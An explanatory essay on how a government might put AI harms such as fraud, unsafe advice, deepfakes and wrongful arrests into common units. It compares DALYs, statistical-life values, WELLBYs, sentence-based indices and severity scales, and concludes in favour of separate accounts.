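Even if the ministry filled most of its table, the columns would be in different units: dollars for fraud, deaths and lost years of healthy life for unsafe advice, and number of people for wrongful arrests. To say which country AI harmed most, the ministry would need a common unit so that it could add these harms together.

### The case for a common unit

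The argument for such a unit has three steps:

1. A government can't pay for every programme that would reduce harm.
2. It therefore has to set priorities, which means comparing what the programmes would achieve.
3. To compare a programme that prevents fraud with one that prevents deaths, it needs a scale that covers both.

Suppose the ministry can fund only one of two $10 million proposals. One would prevent $60 million of fraud and the other eight deaths. If the ministry funds the fraud programme, it has acted as if preventing a death were worth at most $7.5 million. Defenders of common units conclude that a ministry that refuses to set weights still applies them without stating them. In *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a government that avoids health measures such as the DALY still has to make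 trade-offs.

One objection is that people often choose between very different things without measuring them on a common scale. A family can choose between a bigger house and a shorter commute without putting a number on either. The ministry may also have funded the fraud programme because the law required it, or because the evidence for it was better, so the $7.5 million may not reflect anyone's view of what a life is worth.

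Some philosophers go further and argue that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Suppose an official can't say whether it would be better to prevent 100 wrongful arrests or $5 million of fraud. If the two were equally good, preventing another $1,000 of fraud should make the fraud option better. The official probably still couldn't choose, which suggests that neither option is better and that they aren't equal. A defender of common units could reply that the official is just unsure how much prevented fraud is worth one prevented wrongful arrest, and that a range of exchange rates would describe this uncertainty well enough.

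The better argument for a stated rate is consistency. Suppose one department saves one life instead of preventing $20 million of fraud, while another prevents $1 million of fraud instead of saving one life. If both had chosen the other way, the same number of people would have died and residents would have kept another $19 million. Using the same rate in both departments would avoid this waste, although consistency alone doesn't determine what the rate should be.

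Publishing a single figure also has drawbacks. According to *World health by place*, health experts at the League of Nations considered a single health index in 1937 but dropped it because it was likely to obscure local problems. Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* that governments end up funding whatever the figures measure. In Mozambique, a rapid expansion of HIV programmes, partly justified by DALY calculations, drew scarce health workers away from primary care. This affected the health of mothers and children, which the programmes' measures didn't cover.

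The argument from limited budgets seems sound for choosing between programmes, but it doesn't show that a table of harm needs a grand total. Budget decisions depend on how much harm each programme would prevent, and spending on a very large harm may be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to reduce it.

### How surveys produce disability weights

The DALY is the best-developed common unit, and its disability weights show how much judgement such a unit needs. In 1993, a panel of public health experts assigned the first weights. For a 1996 revision, a small group of health professionals compared the value of extending healthy people's lives with that of extending the lives of people with a disabling condition. Critics objected to both the comparison and the choice of people to make it. Since the 2010 round, the weights have come mainly from surveys of the general public.

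The surveys describe two imaginary people in plain language and ask which is healthier. The descriptions are 35 words or fewer, according to *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*. A statistical model uses thousands of these answers to rank the conditions, placing two conditions further apart when respondents agree more about which is healthier. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, repeated the survey in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Results from any two of the countries were strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.86 and 0.94. When the researchers gave some respondents the same pair twice, about three-quarters chose the same person again, compared with the half expected by chance.

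These comparisons show which illnesses are worse but not how bad any of them is compared with death. To measure that, the researchers asked respondents which of two health programmes produced the greater benefit. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly, and the other prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a lifelong illness that isn't fatal. If people considered 1,000 deaths as bad as 5,000 cases of the non-fatal illness, that illness's weight would be 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2.

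The answers to this question were poor. Raising the number of people helped by the second programme from 1,500 to 10,000 should have made it far more popular, but its support rose by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on respondents' education. Haagsma and colleagues concluded that the question may not suit online surveys of the public, and used the existing global weights to set the scale. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* did the same. Surveys are therefore weakest at comparing illness with death, which is the comparison most needed for a common unit.

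People's judgements also vary more between countries than the strong correlations suggest. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey of 37,318 people that produced disability weights differing from the global ones by more than a factor of two for 55 of 226 health states. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) covers a poor community in Cape Town, and Abdi and colleagues report that its weights also differed significantly from the global set. Using one set of weights everywhere keeps countries comparable, but blindness, for example, may well be harder to live with where there is little support.

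Critics also object to the word "healthier". Turner and colleagues explain that the weights now measure only lost health, not wider losses of wellbeing. Critics think this makes the weights too low for conditions such as blindness, because a blind person may be in good health but still face serious obstacles. The restriction matters even more for AI harm, because losing one's savings or spending a night in a police cell is not a health state.

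Using DALYs to set priorities also raises ethical objections. Extending a person's life by ten years normally saves 10 DALYs. If the person has a condition with a weight of 0.3, those years also add 3 DALYs of disability, so the gain is only 7. A programme that protected disabled people from dangerous chatbot advice would therefore score lower than one that saved the same number of people without disabilities. Programmes for older people also score lower, because each death prevented saves fewer years.

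Campbell shows that a successful treatment can increase total DALYs, and so count as harmful if the goal is to minimise them. Suppose treating a couple's infertility saves them 5 DALYs, and they have a child who lives to 80. Because 80 is below the reference life expectancy, the child's death adds 6.6 DALYs, so the treatment appears to add a net 1.6 DALYs. Such results are a reason not to assume that governments should always reduce total DALYs, but the total can still be a useful measure of illness and early death.

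### Putting a price on a death

The obvious alternative is to convert every harm into money, since fraud losses are already in dollars. Economists convert deaths into money with the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $27 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $2.7 million to prevent one expected death. Some estimates come from surveys and others from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs.

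*Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, from the OECD, gives a global value of a statistical life (VSL) of $2.7 million. It recommends $7.1 million for OECD countries as a group, $8.4 million for the European Union and $8.5 million for the United States. To get a value for a single country, the OECD adjusts the value for a group of countries by income.

Value in the country = value in the group × (country's GDP per head ÷ group's GDP per head)^e

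The exponent e is the income elasticity, which the OECD sets at 1, so a country with half the group's income gets half the value. The OECD also recommends testing 1.5 for low- and middle-income countries. If the global figure is adjusted this way, a country with a fifth of the world's average income gets a value of $540,000 with an elasticity of 1 and about $240,000 with 1.5.

Most countries have to borrow a value of a statistical life from estimates made elsewhere. Viscusi and Masterman, in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, propose starting from an American estimate and adjusting it for income. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Topic Note 3 Equity, Transferability and Global Application* (2026) notes that many of the values used to assess safety come from the UK and other high-income countries, and considers how well they apply elsewhere.

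Adjusting for income makes sense when a government is spending its own residents' money. A poor country that paid $7.1 million to prevent one death could probably have saved many more people with the same sum. But in comparisons of harm between countries, the adjustment makes one death in the average OECD country count as much as 13 deaths in a country where each death is valued at $540,000. Burden-of-disease researchers avoid this by using one life expectancy and one set of disability weights for everyone.

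The OECD accepts that a single value may sometimes be more appropriate, for example within the European Union or for policies on climate change and air pollution that affect several countries. The ministry's table seems a similar case, because it is meant to compare what happened to people in different places.

Losing $1,000 is usually far worse for someone who earns $2,500 a year than for someone who earns $50,000. If the ministry values all deaths equally regardless of the victim's income, it should probably also give more weight to each dollar stolen from a poor person.

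Money and DALYs also treat age differently. A death at a younger age adds more DALYs, but the OECD advises against adjusting the monetary value of a death for age. Suppose unsafe advice kills 10 teenagers with 70 years left in one country and 15 pensioners with 15 years left in another. The first country has more DALYs, 700 compared with 225, but the second has the larger loss in money because more people died. To convert DALYs to money, *The hidden costs of Dutch dietary choices* follows Dutch guidelines that value a healthy year at €50,000 to €100,000. At those rates, a death that takes away 40 years of life is valued at €2 million to €4 million.

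### Wellbeing and prison sentences

A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Turner and colleagues describe it as broader than health-based measures. It could include a pensioner's shame and fear after a scam as well as any illness that followed. To count deaths in WELLBYs, researchers must decide which level of life satisfaction is no better than being dead, and a small change in that level can greatly change the result. Turner and colleagues also note that people often adapt to a serious disability, so they may rate their lives higher than outsiders would expect. WELLBYs would then show little lasting harm, even if the person had lost a great deal.

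Crime harm indices instead weight each offence by the number of days in prison it would normally bring, so one serious assault can outweigh many thefts. These weights have some public authority because they come from courts or official guidelines. But sentences depend on the offender's intentions as well as the victim's loss, and they differ between countries for the same offence. If a company's chatbot gives fatal advice by mistake, the company may have committed no crime, and the death would then have a weight of zero.

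### One dataset, several rankings

Suppose two countries have the same population. In country A, AI causes 10 deaths and $1 billion of fraud losses, with 100,000 victims losing $10,000 each. In country B, it causes 100 deaths and $50 million of fraud losses, with 50,000 victims losing $1,000 each. Each person who dies loses 40 years of life. For the wellbeing rows, we assume that each lost year of life counts as a loss of five points of life satisfaction, and that fraud lowers a victim's satisfaction for one year.

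| Unit | Country A | Country B | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALYs, with no illness caused by fraud | 400 | 4,000 | B |
| Money, at $2.7 million per death in both | $1,027 million | $320 million | A |
| Money, at $7.1 million per death in A and $540,000 in B | $1,071 million | $104 million | A |
| WELLBYs, if fraud costs a victim 0.5 points | 52,000 | 45,000 | A |
| WELLBYs, if fraud costs a victim 0.3 points | 32,000 | 35,000 | B |
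| Days in prison, at 100 per fraud and none per death | 10 million | 5 million | A |

When harms are converted to money, the ranking depends on the value assigned to a death. If that value, v, is the same in both countries, they are equally badly off when $1 billion + 10v = $50 million + 100v, so v is about $10.6 million. Country B is worse off at any higher value. Adjusting fraud losses for income would also change the result. If people earn an average of $50,000 in A and $2,500 in B, fraud costs each country 20,000 years of average income, and B is worse off because it has ten times as many deaths.

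All of these rankings are arithmetically correct. A ministry that published only one would be taking a position on how bad fraud is compared with death, even if the table looked purely statistical.

### The exchange rates in a severity scale

Researchers can also introduce rates without choosing them directly. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a severity scale that puts deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms on the same five levels. Dividing the financial loss at one level by the number of people harmed at that level gives the implied rate per person.

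| Point on the scale | People | Financial loss | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of "substantial" | 99 casualties | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Top of "severe" | 1 million deaths | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Threshold of "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The implied value of a death falls from about $1 million to $10,000 within the "severe" level, then rises to $100,000 at the threshold for a catastrophe. It would have stayed at $10,000 if the team had not raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe during testing. The value of a death at the top of the "substantial" level would be higher if "casualties" includes injured people.

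Even $100,000 per death is low. At the OECD's global value, a loss of $100 billion would equal about 37,000 deaths rather than a million. A panellist who thought mainly about money would therefore rate harm as "catastrophic" at a much lower level than one who thought about deaths.

The full scale in the study's supplementary material implies stranger exchange rates for other harms. The top of the "substantial" category includes a leak of identifiable data about 1 million people, which makes the data of about 10,000 people equal to one casualty, or one person's data equal to $100. Election interference with widespread misinformation campaigns counts only as "minor", alongside financial losses of $10,000 to $1 million, though few people would consider a $1 million loss as bad as interference in a national election.

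Saeri and colleagues warn that the descriptions at each level might not be equivalent. For example, they say permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to being as bad as 100 million deaths than the 1 million on the same level. They tested the scale with six experts and think agreeing on a better one would take a separate study. They also say small changes to the descriptions could push some risks above or below their reference point of a 10% chance of catastrophe.

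The team used the scale to help experts rate very different risks, so it would be unfair to treat it as a proposal for valuing lives. But the rates it set between kinds of harm still affected the results. If experts pictured different kinds of harm for different risks, some of the differences in severity came from those rates.

### Harms that fit no unit well

The measured harm from sexual deepfakes depends heavily on what happens to the victim afterwards. In the Almendralejo case, students made fake nude images of their classmates. DALYs would count a girl who developed depression but not one who was humiliated and stayed healthy. A monetary measure would count spending on therapy or a change of school, so a family that couldn't afford either would seem to have lost less. WELLBYs would probably capture more of the harm, provided a survey reached the girls. An index based on prison sentences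 could miss the case entirely in a country where making such images isn't a crime, or where the offenders are too young to go to prison.

Wrongful arrest has a natural unit, the number of days a person spends locked up. Valuing those days by lost wages would put the harm of arresting an unemployed man near zero. The student whom police handcuffed near Baltimore over a bag of chips lost neither health nor income, so his case would add almost nothing to a total in DALYs or dollars.

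Adding up gains and losses can hide the harm from discrimination. Suppose a bank's credit model wrongly refuses 1,000 loans to people in one district, and the bank lends the same money to 1,000 equally reliable people elsewhere. If each loan is worth $2,000 to the person who gets it, one group loses $2 million and the other gains $2 million. The total is zero, but the model has still treated the first group unfairly. WELLBYs would have the same problem, and would also leave out any lasting unfairness to applicants who never learned why the bank refused them. The ministry would have to record who bore the loss as well as its size.

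A loss of democratic trust has no particular victim, and its severity is hard to measure. A survey might find that average trust in elections fell from 6 to 5 on a ten-point scale, but we couldn't tell from that how bad the fall was. It might do little damage if people still accepted the results and voted as before, but the damage could be enormous if the losing side refused to accept the next result. A fixed price per point of trust would put the same value on the harm in both cases.

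### Measures proposed for AI

*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) proposes a "Human Impact Scorecard" for AI systems. The scorecard is based on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are actually able to do and be, such as staying healthy or taking part in community life. An organisation picks the capabilities that matter for its field, chooses a measure for each, and records the results on the scorecard as numbers or descriptions.

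In one of their examples, a hospital official has to choose between two AI systems that detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. The systems differ in their rates of false alarms, which lead to unnecessary treatment, and missed cases, which delay needed care. A scorecard could show these effects to a buyer comparing two products. However, it is closer to a dashboard than to a common unit, and different organisations could choose different capabilities. To use it across countries, the ministry would have to fix the list of capabilities and the measures in advance.

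*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid setting exchange rates between harms by using only the order of severity. The researchers argue that people may agree that an injury is worse than a financial loss, and a financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, but would disagree about how much worse. They analysed 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. They ranked the groups affected, such as users and workers, by the severity of the harm they could suffer, then calculated to what extent each type of harm fell on the highest-ranked groups. Political and physical harms scored highest.

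If each annotation counts once and the points on their curve are joined by straight lines, the score simplifies to a short formula.

Score = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

Suppose one type of harm falls half on the lowest-ranked of three groups and half on the highest, while another falls entirely on the middle group. Both have an average rank of 2 and a score of 0.5. They are equally serious only if the step from the first rank to the second is as large as the step from the second to the third, which is the kind of assumption the team wanted to avoid. The score also stays the same if every group suffers twice as many incidents, so it can't show how much harm a country suffered, though it may help a regulator decide which types of harm to examine first.

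The law firm King & Wood Mallesons and the human rights organisation ICAAD instead match AI harms to ten fundamental human rights. Facial recognition can breach privacy, for example, and biased hiring software can violate the right to equality. The mapping includes harms like the loan refusals even when no money or health is lost overall. It doesn't measure how serious a violation is, and both organisations stress that deciding whether one occurred requires examining the system, its context and the law more closely. Counting violations would also measure total harm poorly, because a leaked phone number and a month in jail would each count as one.

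### A total, a dashboard or separate accounts

The ministry could publish one total, a dashboard of many indicators, or a few separate accounts that it never adds together. With separate accounts, it could report illness and death in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and financial losses after refunds in dollars adjusted for local prices. A third could list rights violations by type, along with the number of days people were detained in wrongful arrests. A fourth could cover harm to elections, such as changed votes and lost trust.

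| Form | What a government could decide with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single total | How to rank countries, or divide one budget among all harms | The answer depends on weights that few readers will check |
| Dashboard | Which harms are changing and need investigation | Politicians can pick the indicator that suits them |
| Separate accounts | How to divide a budget within one kind of harm, or compare countries on it | Most pairs of countries have no overall ranking |

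Without weights, the ministry can say that one country is worse off overall only if it is worse off in every account. If four accounts were unrelated, this would happen for about one pair of countries in eight (2 × 0.5⁴). With a dashboard of 20 unrelated indicators, it would happen for about one pair in 500,000. Real accounts would probably be correlated, because countries that use a lot of AI may suffer more harm of several kinds, but many pairs would still have no clear order.

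Separate accounts seem the best choice for the ministry's table. They let the ministry add up harms that share a unit, and a pensioner who loses her savings and becomes depressed can appear under both money and health without being counted twice in a total. The rights account would still involve some hard choices, because days in detention and fake sexual images have no shared unit.

When readers want an overall comparison, the ministry could publish the rate at which the ranking changes instead of choosing a rate. For the two invented countries, it would report that B is worse off than A only if a death counts for more than $10.6 million of fraud. The same method works for budgets. A minister's choice between preventing $60 million of fraud and preventing eight deaths depends on whether a death counts for more than $7.5 million, and the minister would have to defend the answer in public.
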